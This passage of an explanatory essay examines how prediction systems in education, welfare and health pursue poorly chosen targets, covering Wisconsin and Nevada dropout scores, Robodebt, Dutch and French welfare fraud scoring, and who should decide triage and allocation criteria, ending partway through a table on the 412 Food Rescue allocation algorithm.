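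Improving a model's predictions may be a poor use of money. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares improving a model with expanding the number of people an agency can screen. In its mathematical analysis, extra capacity does more good unless the model explains none or nearly all of the differences in outcomes. An education department that already has a reasonable ranking might therefore do better to hire counsellors than to refine its model.

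### Why a successful warning can look wrong

Dropout scores are hard to evaluate because they are supposed to change whether pupils graduate, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains. Suppose 100 pupils each have a score of 70, which accurately predicts that 70 of them would graduate without extra help. Their school tutors them and 80 graduate. An auditor who compares scores with results will conclude that the model was wrong by 10 points, even though the tutoring helped 10 more pupils graduate.

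A model trained on these results would then give similar pupils a score of 80, just as the hospital patients look low-risk because doctors always treat them at once. In Wisconsin, that score would take the pupils out of the high-risk group, and they might lose the help that produced these results. Conversely, if all of a system's predictions come true, schools may have ignored it. To tell the difference, an education department has to record what schools did for each pupil, which Wisconsin did not do systematically.

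Pupils did not help choose the target and often did not know about the scores. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), two Black students from Wisconsin recall that many of their peers were surprised to learn about the system. They objected to the words "high risk", which they thought would discourage the pupils schools were trying to help.

The state stopped giving schools the scores on 12 October 2023, after critical reporting by The Markup. Wisconsin DPI told districts in a letter that it wanted to explore tools that better met the needs of school staff and pupils. It had not restored the scores by August 2026. In 2024–25, 92 per cent of pupils graduated on time, the highest rate since the state began using its current measure in 2009–10, according to Wisconsin DPI's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. Most of those pupils were in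 eighth grade while the system was still running, so the graduation rate doesn't show that schools could do without the scores.

### Nevada's definition of "at risk"

Nevada used a score of this kind to distribute the extra funding it gives schools for pupils it considers at risk. The state used to identify these pupils by family income, but it switched to a score from Infinite Campus, the company that supplies its pupil-records software. The score uses grades, attendance and many other factors to estimate how likely a pupil is to graduate. *The New York Times* reported in October 2024 that the number of pupils considered at risk had fallen from over 270,000 in 2022 to under 65,000. Some schools with many low-income pupils lost money they had relied on.

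By adopting the score, Nevada changed the purpose of the money from offsetting poverty to preventing dropout, and a vendor's model helped determine who qualified. There is a reasonable case for the change, because income is a crude proxy for needing help at school, since many poor pupils do well, and dividing a fixed budget among fewer pupils gives each of them more. But poverty also makes schooling harder for children who will graduate anyway, and the old definition included them.

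The score also creates a bad incentive, because a school that gets its pupils back on course may lose the funding that paid for the help. An income test doesn't have this problem, since improving a child's grades doesn't change the family's income.

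## What does welfare scoring show about badly chosen objectives?

Nevada used a score to decide which pupils would bring their schools extra money. Welfare agencies more often use scores to find people who may have been overpaid. A high score can lead to an investigation, a stopped payment or a demand for repayment.

There is better evidence about welfare scoring than about scoring in health or education, partly because a person who gets a letter claiming a debt knows that something has happened and can take it to court. A patient whom a hospital never considers for extra care gets no such letter. In Australia and the Netherlands, disputes over debt letters led to public inquiries that could question officials and obtain their documents. Journalists also obtained one Dutch city's entire model. But inquiries tend to follow scandals, so these cases can't show how often welfare scoring goes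 wrong.

### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and used a fixed rule, with no machine learning. Its purpose was to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their pay. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) describes how it worked:

1. The Department of Human Services took a person's pay for the whole year from tax records.
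2. It spread that pay evenly over the year's fortnights.
3. It calculated how far the average exceeded the pay the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. It invited the person to prove that the difference was wrong.
5. If they could not, it demanded money back.

The law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, so the rule was reliable only for people with steady pay. Suppose Mia and Dan each earn A$26,000 in an Australian financial year (July to June), and both claim a benefit from January to June. In this simplified example, the benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar above A$100 that they earn in that fortnight.

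| | Mia | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per fortnight, July to December | A$1,000 | A$2,000 |
| Pay per fortnight, January to June | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit correctly paid per fortnight | A$150 | A$600 |
| Average pay per fortnight over the year | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due according to the average | A$150 | A$150 |
| "Debt" after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Dan reported his pay truthfully and was entitled to every dollar he received. To clear himself, he would have to find evidence, possibly years old, of when he had worked, since the scheme went back to 2010–11.

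Robodebt also looked only for people whose average pay was higher than the pay they had reported. Suppose Eve has no pay until January, then earns and reports A$900 a fortnight while claiming. Her average is A$450, so the same arithmetic would suggest that the department had underpaid her by A$2,925. That figure would be as false as Dan's debt, but Robodebt would never have produced it, because her average is lower than her reported pay.

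Dan's situation was much more common than Mia's. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the later public inquiry and summarised the results in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation. Among people who had earnings, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments and about 5 per cent of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income all year. Whiteford points out that governments had changed the law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage people on benefits to take part-time and casual work. People who took such work were the most likely to be given false debts under Robodebt.

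### Who approved the rule?

Officials proposed the scheme as a way to save money. In February 2015, the social services minister, Scott Morrison, authorised them to develop it further. A cabinet committee approved it the next month as one of 51 social services proposals for the budget. The plan was to carry out 866,857 checks and save about A$1 billion.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in its *Report* (2023) that the proposal put to the committee left out the averaging and the legal obstacles to it. The Department of Social Services had already advised that averaging was unlawful. The ministers therefore approved an aim and a savings figure without being told the rule that would produce the savings. The commissioner criticised the lengths to which officials would go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings".

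In 2026, the anti-corruption commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while officials were preparing the proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and found it lawful. The commission cleared four other people, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, and referred no one for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that Morrison was among those cleared, and that the commission blamed departmental failings for his failure to realise that the advice he received was misleading.

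The scheme ended after Deanna Amato, who had worked for half a year and then become a student, brought a test case in 2019. The government conceded that her debt was unlawful. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

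The government cancelled the debts and refunded the money. It also paid A$112 million in compensation in 2022, but the claimants' lawyers appealed that settlement after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. Services Australia reports in *New robodebt class action settlement* that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, and that the lawyers expected to make the first payments between October 2026 and March 2027. That would be A$3,800 each if shared equally among the roughly 125,000 registered claimants. The judge thanked two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, well over twice what it was supposed to save.

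### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud. Parliament and ministers had demanded a tougher approach after a scandal over organised benefit fraud in 2013. The authority used a risk model to choose which applications its staff should check, and treated many small mistakes as fraud.

The consequences were out of proportion to the mistakes. The authority interpreted the law to mean that parents who had not paid their full share of the childcare costs were entitled to nothing. A parent who could not show that they had paid the last €200 might have to repay a €10,000 allowance. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until 2019.

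Parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament exposed the scandal over several years. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned in January 2021. It had promised €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and more to those with larger losses.

How much of the harm came from the model is unclear. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, gives an algorithm "a leading role", but the group's *Methodology* for a study of Rotterdam says the extent of that role remains unclear. The Dutch data protection authority criticised the model's use of nationality, which could steer suspicion towards foreigners. But even a model that chose parents fairly would have sent them into a process that could demand repayment of a year's allowance over a small error. In this case, the action that followed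 a flag was at least as badly chosen as what the model predicted.

### What Rotterdam's model learned

Rotterdam's system used machine learning, and more is known about it because the city disclosed the model. The city built it with the consulting firm Accenture and used it from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. Each year, the city chose about 1,000 of the highest scorers to investigate. Some had to produce documents, and others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. Hundreds of people lost their benefits, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*.

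The city trained the model on people it had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The "yes" label included unintentional breaches of the rules, so the word "fraud" overstated the target variable, which was whether an investigator had found a breach.

The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, languages and caseworkers' comments on appearance. To test individual inputs, the journalists made two copies of the training data, changed everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as men. When the journalists varied language in the same way, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. A profile that combined several characteristics of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as the profile of a single Dutch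 man.

These comparisons show how the inputs affected the model's scores, but not whether its flags were wrong more often for women or migrants. To test that, the journalists would have needed to know which people had broken the rules, but the city withheld that information to protect privacy.

The training data is another reason for doubt. About half of the people in it had a "yes" label, but the city found a breach in only about 21 per cent of the cases it investigated at random. The data also included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have had about 880. Age was still the most important input, and being young raised a person's score.

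The training data mixed people chosen at random with people investigated after anonymous tips or as part of themed checks on particular groups. This can create a false pattern even if every investigator is fair. Suppose 20 per cent of both men and women have broken a rule. The city investigates 100 women after tips and finds that 60 have broken a rule, then investigates 100 men in a themed check and finds that 30 have. In the records, women look twice as likely as men to break the rules. A model trained on these records will pick out more women, and if the city adds those cases to the data, the error may persist.

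Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50 per cent better at finding breaches than random selection. Applying that improvement to the 21 per cent rate would raise the number of breaches found in 1,000 investigations from 210 to about 315. About 685 people would still face an investigation despite having committed no breach.

The city had written code to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, but confirmed that it never used that code. WIRED reports that the city paused the model in 2021 after outside auditors warned that some of the data could produce biased results and that people could not tell whether they had been flagged. The city says other internal checks had already found bias by then, and that it changed the inputs four times but could not remove it. According to The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023), the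 public did not get a full account of the model until 2023, six years after it went into use. Even then, the journalists had the training data only because the city had accidentally left it in the code of some charts.

### SyRI and the French case

Outsiders never got to examine SyRI (System Risk Indication), a national Dutch system. A 2014 law allowed public bodies to combine records on work, tax, housing, debts, benefits and much else, and to search them for signs of benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. Local authorities and national agencies could ask the government to run SyRI in a particular area, and they chose mainly poorer neighbourhoods.

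Civil society groups and a trade union federation sued. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But the government would not disclose the risk model or the indicators it used, so the court could not check whether the intrusion was justified or whether the system discriminated. The government did not appeal.

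The ruling did not establish that SyRI had chosen the wrong people, because nobody had the information to show that. The Dutch parliament had approved SyRI, whereas Australian officials had no legal basis for Robodebt's averaging. But a legal mandate to search for fraud was not enough when the public could not find out how the search worked.

In France, the national family-benefits agency, Cnaf, calculates more than 13 million scores a month to decide whose claims to check. According to *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2024), by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, the score estimates the chance that a person has received too much in benefits. In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026.

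La Quadrature du Net objects in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that low income, unemployment and disability benefits all raise a person's score. It adds that the French ombudsman supported the charge of discrimination in an opinion to the court. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Cnaf had told reporters that it had never checked the model for bias. Cnaf later carried out an internal study of both the old model and the replacement it introduced in January 2026, and the claimants say the study acknowledges discriminatory effects.

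Cnaf has published the new model's code and has an ethics committee that includes associations of benefit users. The claimants expected a hearing in spring 2026 on their claim of unlawful discrimination, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

### Why agencies look for overpayment

All these systems searched for people who had received too much or broken a rule. None set out to find people who had received too little or had never claimed a benefit they were entitled to, though the same records could often help find them too. For example, an agency that can match tax records to benefit payments can look for people with very low incomes and no benefit as well as people with undeclared pay.

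Rotterdam told the journalists that it wanted to discover changes in people's lives quickly so that they would not receive "too much or too little income for too long". But it trained the model on a label that recorded breaches of the rules. A recipient who had followed every rule and was still getting too little counted as "no fraud", so the model was not trained to give that person a high score.

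Money helps explain the imbalance, because an agency can report a saving when it finds an overpayment but has to spend more when it finds an unclaimed benefit. Robodebt entered the budget as a savings measure, and a search for underpayments would have reduced the savings. Unclaimed benefits can also add up to large amounts. French government statisticians estimated that about a third of the households entitled to the country's minimum income in 2018 did not claim it.

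A better objective would be to pay each person the right amount. France has taken a step towards this by filling in claimants' income declarations with data from employers and other agencies, which can prevent both overpayments and underpayments. This does not help people who never apply, because they have no declaration to fill in. Finding them would also require the state to combine personal records, and the objections to SyRI's secrecy would apply even to a system meant to help people.

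The systems differed more in how they chose people. Rotterdam's model was trained on past investigations, most of which did not target people at random. Robodebt was not trained on data, and the Dutch government never revealed enough about SyRI to establish whether it was. Better training data might have improved Rotterdam's model, but it could not have helped Robodebt, whose error was in the arithmetic.

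### The officials' case

Welfare agencies do lose public money to fraud and mistakes. Cnaf reports that it detected more than €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million the year before. In Rotterdam, about one in five people chosen at random had broken some rule, even if many had done so by mistake. The city also argued that the longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the worse the outcome for the person who must repay. An agency that can carry out only 1,000 investigations has to choose whom to investigate, and a model that finds more breaches could spare many honest people a visit.

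Dropping the model would not eliminate bias either. People designed Rotterdam's themed investigations, which could single out all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Dutch tax officials also used nationality when they looked for organised fraud. A model is easier to test in some respects. The journalists could change a claimant's recorded sex from female to male and compare the scores, but nobody can do that with a caseworker's memory of past claimants. Amsterdam later spent years trying to build a fairer model, but in a pilot it was still biased and did no better than caseworkers.

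This is a good argument for comparing models with caseworkers and with random selection, which treats everyone alike and shows how common mistakes are. It is a weaker defence of the systems described here, because Robodebt replaced human checks that might have caught its errors, and Rotterdam never ran the bias test it had written. The amount of fraud detected also doesn't show how much an agency gains overall, because it leaves out the cost of investigating people who have done nothing wrong.

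### What carries over to health and education?

The problem with past records also applies to health and education. Rotterdam had records of breaches only where someone had investigated, and a hospital has records of diabetes only where someone has tested for it. In both cases, the model learns partly from where staff have looked. A health service could copy Rotterdam's use of random sampling and test some patients whatever their scores, to find out how much illness its records miss. Schools could do the same with a short reading test or an interview.

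The American cost model picked out people who already used a lot of care and missed those who went without it, much as a fraud model misses people who never claim. Robodebt resembles England's exam model in that both applied a pattern from a larger total to individuals it did not fit. Dan's annual pay was a poor guide to his pay in March, just as a school's past results were a poor guide to how its best pupil would do.

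A flag usually has a different effect in health and education, however. The Rotterdam model harmed migrant mothers by giving them high scores, while the model in the American hospital harmed Black patients by giving them scores that were too low. A wrong flag in a care programme may waste a nurse's time, but in a welfare office it can cost an honest person their income. Health and education services that offer help should therefore worry more about the people they miss, and the Dutch and Australian cases offer little guidance on how many wrong flags such services should accept.

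Some uses of AI in health and education are closer to welfare scoring. A school that uses software to accuse pupils of cheating, or an insurer that uses it to refuse treatment, also puts the burden of proof on the person singled out. Robodebt is a direct warning for these services, because a pupil may find it as hard to prove who wrote an essay as Dan would to prove when he had worked.

Welfare scoring is least useful as a guide to how faults in health and education systems will be discovered. Robodebt's victims could point to a sum of money, and a court could cancel the debt. But a pupil who never got tutoring, or a patient who never got a nurse, may not know that a score played any part, and a court can't easily make up for the lost time.

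## Who has a legitimate claim to decide?

Nobody told the Australian ministers who approved Robodebt how it would calculate debts. But even people who fully understand a system can disagree about what it should do, so someone needs the authority to decide. A decision is legitimate if the right people made it in the right way, even if it is wrong. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* gives the example of a fair trial, after which people can accept a "not guilty" verdict even if they think the defendant did it.

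### One bed, three patients

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and three patients who need it. The hospital wants a triage tool, which is software that ranks patients when there isn't enough care for everyone, and must decide which patients it should rank first.

| Patient | Chance of survival without the bed | Chance of survival with the bed | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
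| Nora | 5% | 15% | 10 |
| Omar | 30% | 75% | 45 |
| Petra | 60% | 95% | 35 |

Nora gets the bed if the tool favours the sickest patient, and Omar gets it if the tool favours the patient who will benefit most. A developer might also train the tool to predict who will survive after treatment, which would favour Petra. That target is the easiest to train for, because hospital records show which treated patients survived.

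Germany has had a long dispute over a similar choice, in rules for doctors rather than software. During the Covid-19 pandemic, people with severe disabilities complained that they might be disadvantaged if intensive care ran short. The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) ordered the legislature to protect them as soon as possible. Under the law that followed in December 2022, doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival. They could not count disability, age or frailty against anyone, and two experienced doctors normally had to examine the patients independently and agree.

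Doctors then challenged the law, and in November 2025 the court struck it down, according to the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2025). The court held that the law restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession, and that only Germany's states, not the federal parliament, had the power to regulate triage in this way. Two of the eight judges dissented. The court did not decide whether short-term survival was an acceptable criterion.

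### Elected politicians

Battisti and Mannelli (2025), in *Who decides who goes first?*, argue that elected politicians, or people they appoint, should choose the criteria for rationing care. Everyone covered by a national health service has a claim to its resources, and people disagree about values in ways that evidence can't resolve. Elections at least give these people a say in who decides. Governments already make choices that depend just as much on values when they divide spending between health and education. Battisti and Mannelli propose a committee on which doctors, lawyers and ethicists advise but only politicians vote, perhaps three from the majority and two from the minority.

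One objection is that these choices are too technical for politicians. Battisti and Mannelli reply that a politician doesn't need medical training to consider whether younger patients should come first. That is a good answer for the choice between Nora and Omar. But a politician who chose to favour the greatest benefit could easily miss that the developer's tool favoured Petra. The experts on the committee would have to look for such mistakes and report them.

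Politicians also have too little time. The political theorists Hutton Ferris and Kniess note in *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* (2026) that officials do most policy work because legislatures can't handle the volume. They would still give elected politicians the last word where possible, since politicians have to weigh health against other needs and answer to voters. But elections protect small groups less well. In Germany, for example, disabled people had to go to court before parliament passed a triage law.

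### Doctors and other professionals

Professionals know things about individual cases that a general rule leaves out. *Besser spät als nie* (2025), an editorial in the German medical journal Hessisches Ärzteblatt, welcomed the court's ruling on the grounds that no law can ever regulate triage. It argued that each case needs its own decision, based on medical judgement, ethics and humanity.

Battisti and Mannelli object that two doctors could then treat similar patients differently, without anyone examining the values behind either decision. They distinguish choosing a criterion from applying it. Estimating Omar's chance of survival requires medical training, but that training doesn't show whether his larger gain should count for more than Nora's greater need.

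A group of doctors can be more consistent than individuals. In the first wave of the pandemic, a group of Italian clinicians published criteria for allocating intensive care, so patients could at least learn the rules in advance. But professionals also have their own interests and loyalties. The German doctors went to court to defend their freedom to practise, and teachers in England tended to estimate their pupils' grades generously.

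### The people affected

Many democratic theorists think people are entitled to take part in decisions that affect them, because they have to live with the results. They may also notice dangers that others overlook, as disabled people in Germany did.

But Nora, Omar and Petra are all affected, and each would benefit from a different tool. They may also be too ill to speak. Organisations can represent some patients, but not everyone who might need the bed. Germany's disability council, the Deutscher Behindertenrat, warned in *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025) that patients' protection could now depend on where they live. Berlin's state government, the Berliner Senat, has since concluded that the states should work together on rules as uniform as possible.

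Parents usually speak for young children, but parents disagree with one another. In San Francisco, both supporters and opponents of neighbourhood schools claimed to speak for poorer families.

Developers who want to involve affected people often use substitutes. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues reviewed 80 papers on participatory AI and interviewed 12 of their authors. Most projects consulted people on particular details but did not let them make the main design decisions. Because time and money were short, some had other people, or even algorithms, stand in for those affected. A language model that imitates patients may suggest useful questions, but it can't consent on their behalf.

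Affected groups have a weak claim to choose the whole ranking of patients, but a stronger one to help set limits on it. People can agree that doctors should not count disability against a patient without agreeing on which of two patients should get a bed.

### The general public

Healthy people don't know whether they will one day be in Nora's position or Omar's, so they may judge the choice more impartially than patients or doctors. According to Hutton Ferris and Kniess, a varied group of citizens may also notice things that experts miss, because experts tend to have similar educations and social backgrounds and can share the same blind spots. Citizens' juries are one way to bring such a group together.

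People with little at stake may also overlook what matters to those with more at stake. In the late 1980s, Oregon consulted the public on which treatments its Medicaid programme should cover. Participants ranked vasectomies above hip replacements, even though a hip replacement can relieve severe pain and help someone walk. Hutton Ferris and Kniess find no evidence so far that citizens' assemblies reliably lead to better decisions. Voters also can't remove an assembly's members if they dislike the result.

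### Individuals choosing for themselves

If a system serves one person at a time, that person may be able to set its goal. For example, a patient considering an operation could tell an AI adviser whether they care more about relieving pain or avoiding risk.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) criticises other researchers' proposal to use predictions of death within a year to decide which Medicare patients should get new hips or knees. Giving the operations planned for the riskiest 10 per cent to lower-risk patients would have avoided 10,512 operations on people who soon died. But it would also have delayed surgery for 38,533 people who survived, nearly four for every operation avoided. Some of the high-risk patients might have accepted the danger, but the proposal gave them no choice.

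Even a personal system needs some limits. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) proposes judging an assistant by how well it meets the needs of both its user and society. Pupils may also want something that harms their learning, such as a finished homework answer. And individual choice can't settle rationing, since Nora can refuse the bed but can't give herself priority over Omar.

### Accountability for reasonableness

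Norman Daniels and James Sabin tried to make rationing decisions legitimate without first settling what justice requires. They introduced their framework, accountability for reasonableness, in a 1997 article about American health insurers, as *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* recounts. They assumed that people would find it easier to agree on a fair process than on principles for sharing out care. The process has four conditions:

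- **Publicity:** decision-makers publish their decisions and the reasons for them.
- **Relevance:** the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant. Fair-minded people, as *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* explains, are those who look for terms they can justify to one another.
- **Appeals:** people can challenge a decision, and decision-makers can revise it when new evidence or arguments appear.
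- **Enforcement:** the institution itself or a public regulator makes sure that decision-makers meet the other conditions.

To meet these conditions, the hospital would have to state publicly whether its tool ranks patients by need, benefit or survival, and explain why. Patients' groups would need a chance to challenge that choice before a shortage, since Omar can't wait for a committee to hear his appeal. For urgent cases, a second doctor could check the tool's estimate.

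Critics argue that the relevance condition is too vague. Fair-minded people could accept either "help the sickest" or "do the most good" as a relevant reason, so the condition can't be used to choose between Nora and Omar. Daniels saw the framework as a way to make a choice acceptable when several answers are reasonable. But the framework doesn't settle who should make that choice.

It also does not require decision-makers to involve the public. Daniels thought that members of the public could contribute useful reasons, but could not represent people who had not elected them and could not remove them. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* describes a programme to reduce waiting times in Ontario, Canada, that involved many interested groups but not the public. As a result, nobody could tell whether the public would have considered the experts' reasons relevant.

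### Gabriel's case for a fair process

Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), written at the AI company DeepMind, extends this kind of argument to AI in general. Gabriel starts from the philosopher John Rawls's view that reasonable people will always hold different moral beliefs. Even someone who had found the correct moral theory could not prove it to everyone else, and building it into powerful AI would force it on people who reject it. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people can accept as fair despite their differences.

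He doesn't think developers can avoid the problem by training AI on human behaviour. They would still have to decide whose behaviour to use, and people's choices don't show what they ought to do.

Gabriel considers several ways to find fair principles. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people support for different reasons, as many do with human rights. Such a consensus could rule out a triage tool that discriminates against disabled people, but it probably wouldn't settle whether need or benefit should come first.

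Another is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. With an equal chance of being any of the three patients, they would have a 47 per cent chance of survival if Omar got the bed, 43 per cent if Petra did and 35 per cent if Nora did. People who wanted the best average would choose Omar, but those who cared most about the worst-off patient would choose Nora, whose chance would otherwise stay at 5 per cent. Gabriel tentatively suggests that people behind the veil would give some priority to the worst-off.

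People could also combine their views through voting or public debate. No voting rule satisfies every requirement that seems reasonable, but a vote can show that people have actually endorsed a principle.

Someone must first decide who may take part and how, and that decision could require another fair process. Gabriel acknowledges this problem. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that the principles will be legitimate only if people's right to influence them has already been recognised.

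A public health service has an easier starting point than a global AI developer, because its country already has elections, laws and courts. In the hospital's case, an elected body could choose between need and benefit after a public debate, and disabled people could help write the limits. Doctors would then estimate each patient's chances. The German dispute shows that this arrangement also needs clear rules about which elected body has the power to decide.

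### Should anyone be allowed to build it?

A fair process could still approve a system that doesn't work. Wang and colleagues argue that a system that uses "predictive optimization" should count as illegitimate unless its developers can justify it, whoever chose its aim. They use the term for systems in which machine learning predicts something about a person's future and an organisation uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. They object not to aims such as reducing deaths but to replacing debate about how to achieve them with a search for the most accurate prediction.

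They identify seven recurring flaws:

- A good prediction may not show which action would help.
- The target variable may not match the real aim.
- The people in the training data may differ from those the system judges.
- Many social outcomes are hard to predict at all.
- Technical adjustments can't remove the deeper causes of unequal results.
- People may have no practical way to challenge a decision.
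- People may change their behaviour to get a better score.

The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and chose eight systems to examine closely, including Navigate, a tool for predicting which students will drop out, and Optum's Impact Pro. They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system. Because they picked prominent cases, the result doesn't show that all such systems fail, but it is a good reason to ask developers for evidence before a system goes into use. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, Wang and colleagues no longer call the approach "presumptively illegitimate", but argue that it fails on its own terms.

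But existing decisions may be no better. People can be biased and inconsistent, and they often can't explain their judgements. Simple written rules can be crude, and well-organised groups may persuade officials to favour them. Wang and colleagues discuss these problems and accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if no alternative, including shutting it down, would fix its faults without causing other serious harm. Doctors at the American hospital that used Impact Pro corrected very little of its bias, so removing a model and relying on doctors' judgement is not necessarily safer.

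Wang and colleagues suggest other options, including simple categories. When Covid-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities prioritised groups such as health workers and older people. The public could understand these categories and argue about them, and putting health workers near the front was a way to recognise their service as well as their risk. The categories still relied partly on prediction, since age strongly predicts the risk of death, but people could see how officials had used age.

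Another option is a partial lottery, which draws at random among people who meet a minimum standard. The hospital could use one if its tool can't estimate benefit precisely. Suppose each estimated gain could be wrong by 10 percentage points either way. Omar's gain would then lie between 35 and 55 points and Petra's between 25 and 45, so the hospital could not reliably tell which of them would benefit more. Nora's gain would be at most 20 points. A hospital that chose to favour benefit could reasonably draw lots between Omar and Petra, but it would still owe Nora an explanation of why it put benefit before need.

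## What changes when affected people help design the system?

Doctors and politicians wrote the triage rules in Germany, though disabled people could challenge them. Participatory design lets affected people take part in decisions while a system is still being designed. It began in Scandinavia in the 1960s as a way to involve workers in planning their own jobs. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) describes an early project, UTOPIA, in which a legal agreement backed by a trade union protected the workers' influence.

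People now use the term "participation" for very different amounts of power. At a food charity in Pittsburgh, participants' priorities became the rule for sharing out donations. In Amsterdam, welfare recipients and their advocates could comment on a fraud model and improve parts of it but could not stop it.

### A ranking built from people's priorities

412 Food Rescue collects food that shops and caterers can't sell in time. When a donor calls, a dispatcher chooses an organisation to receive the food, such as a shelter, and a volunteer delivers it. On a busy day, one dispatcher may handle more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whatever was convenient, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations.

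The charity wanted software to suggest recipients, but its staff were unsure how to balance need against distance. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time. But donors are often in wealthier areas, so it also favours organisations there. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year helping people involved with the charity to settle the balance themselves:

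1. From earlier interviews, the researchers chose eight factors, including travel time, local poverty and the time since an organisation last received food.
2. Each participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary organisations and said which of the two should get a donation.
3. The researchers used these answers to train a separate model for each participant.
4. Participants could also write their own scoring rule by giving points to each factor.
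5. Those who had done both compared the two versions and picked the one closer to their views. Ten chose the trained model and five chose their own rule.
6. For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the available organisations, and the software combines the rankings.
7. A dispatcher sees the top twelve and makes the final choice.

The trained models are simple. Each one adds up the factors, using that participant's weights:

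score = w₁ × travel time + w₂ × poverty rate + w₃ × weeks since last donation + …

Training finds the weights that best reproduce the participant's choices, allowing for some inconsistency. On 50 new pairs, the models matched participants' answers about 83 per cent of the time on average. For one volunteer, the figure was 56 per cent, little better than chance.

Building the models also made people examine their views. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, but while writing a rule, she or he decided that size should not matter. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, and learned that many did not.

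However, the answers depended partly on how they were collected. One employee favoured poor areas when she wrote a rule, but short trips when she chose between paired options. She kept the model trained on her choices because it was closer to how she worked. Someone else might have thought the written rule was a better guide to what the charity should do.

### Counting the votes

The software combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives points by rank. If there are three options, each model gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its last. Suppose five models rank three organisations for a carload of bread:

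| Rankings | Food pantry | Shelter | After-school club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models: pantry, shelter, club | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two models: shelter, club, pantry | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

The shelter wins even though three of the five models rank the pantry first, because the other two rank it last. Some people would see this as a strength of the Borda count, since it favours options that everyone finds acceptable.

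But if the club is closed that day, only two options are left. Each first-place ranking then earns 1 point, and the pantry beats the shelter by 3 points to 2. The bread now goes to the pantry instead, even though nobody has changed their mind about the pantry or the shelter.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that problems of this kind are unavoidable. If there are at least three options and voters may rank them in any order, no method of combining the rankings into one can meet all of these conditions:

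- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how voters rank those two.
- No single voter always gets their way.

The Borda count fails the second condition. Someone has to choose which fault to accept, so participants can't avoid a value judgement by handing the decision to a formula. This matters little for donated bread, since an organisation that misses one donation may well get the next, but it would matter more for a school place, which a child may have only one chance to get.

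Participants also had to decide how much each group's vote should count. All but one thought it should depend on people's roles. On average, they gave staff 46 per cent of the vote, recipient organisations 24 per cent, volunteers 19 per cent and donors 11 per cent. Three models came from staff and eight from recipient organisations, so under the weights participants chose, one employee's model counted about five times as much as one recipient organisation's.

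### Did participation make the donations fairer?

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had already handled in 2018, and compared the results:

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
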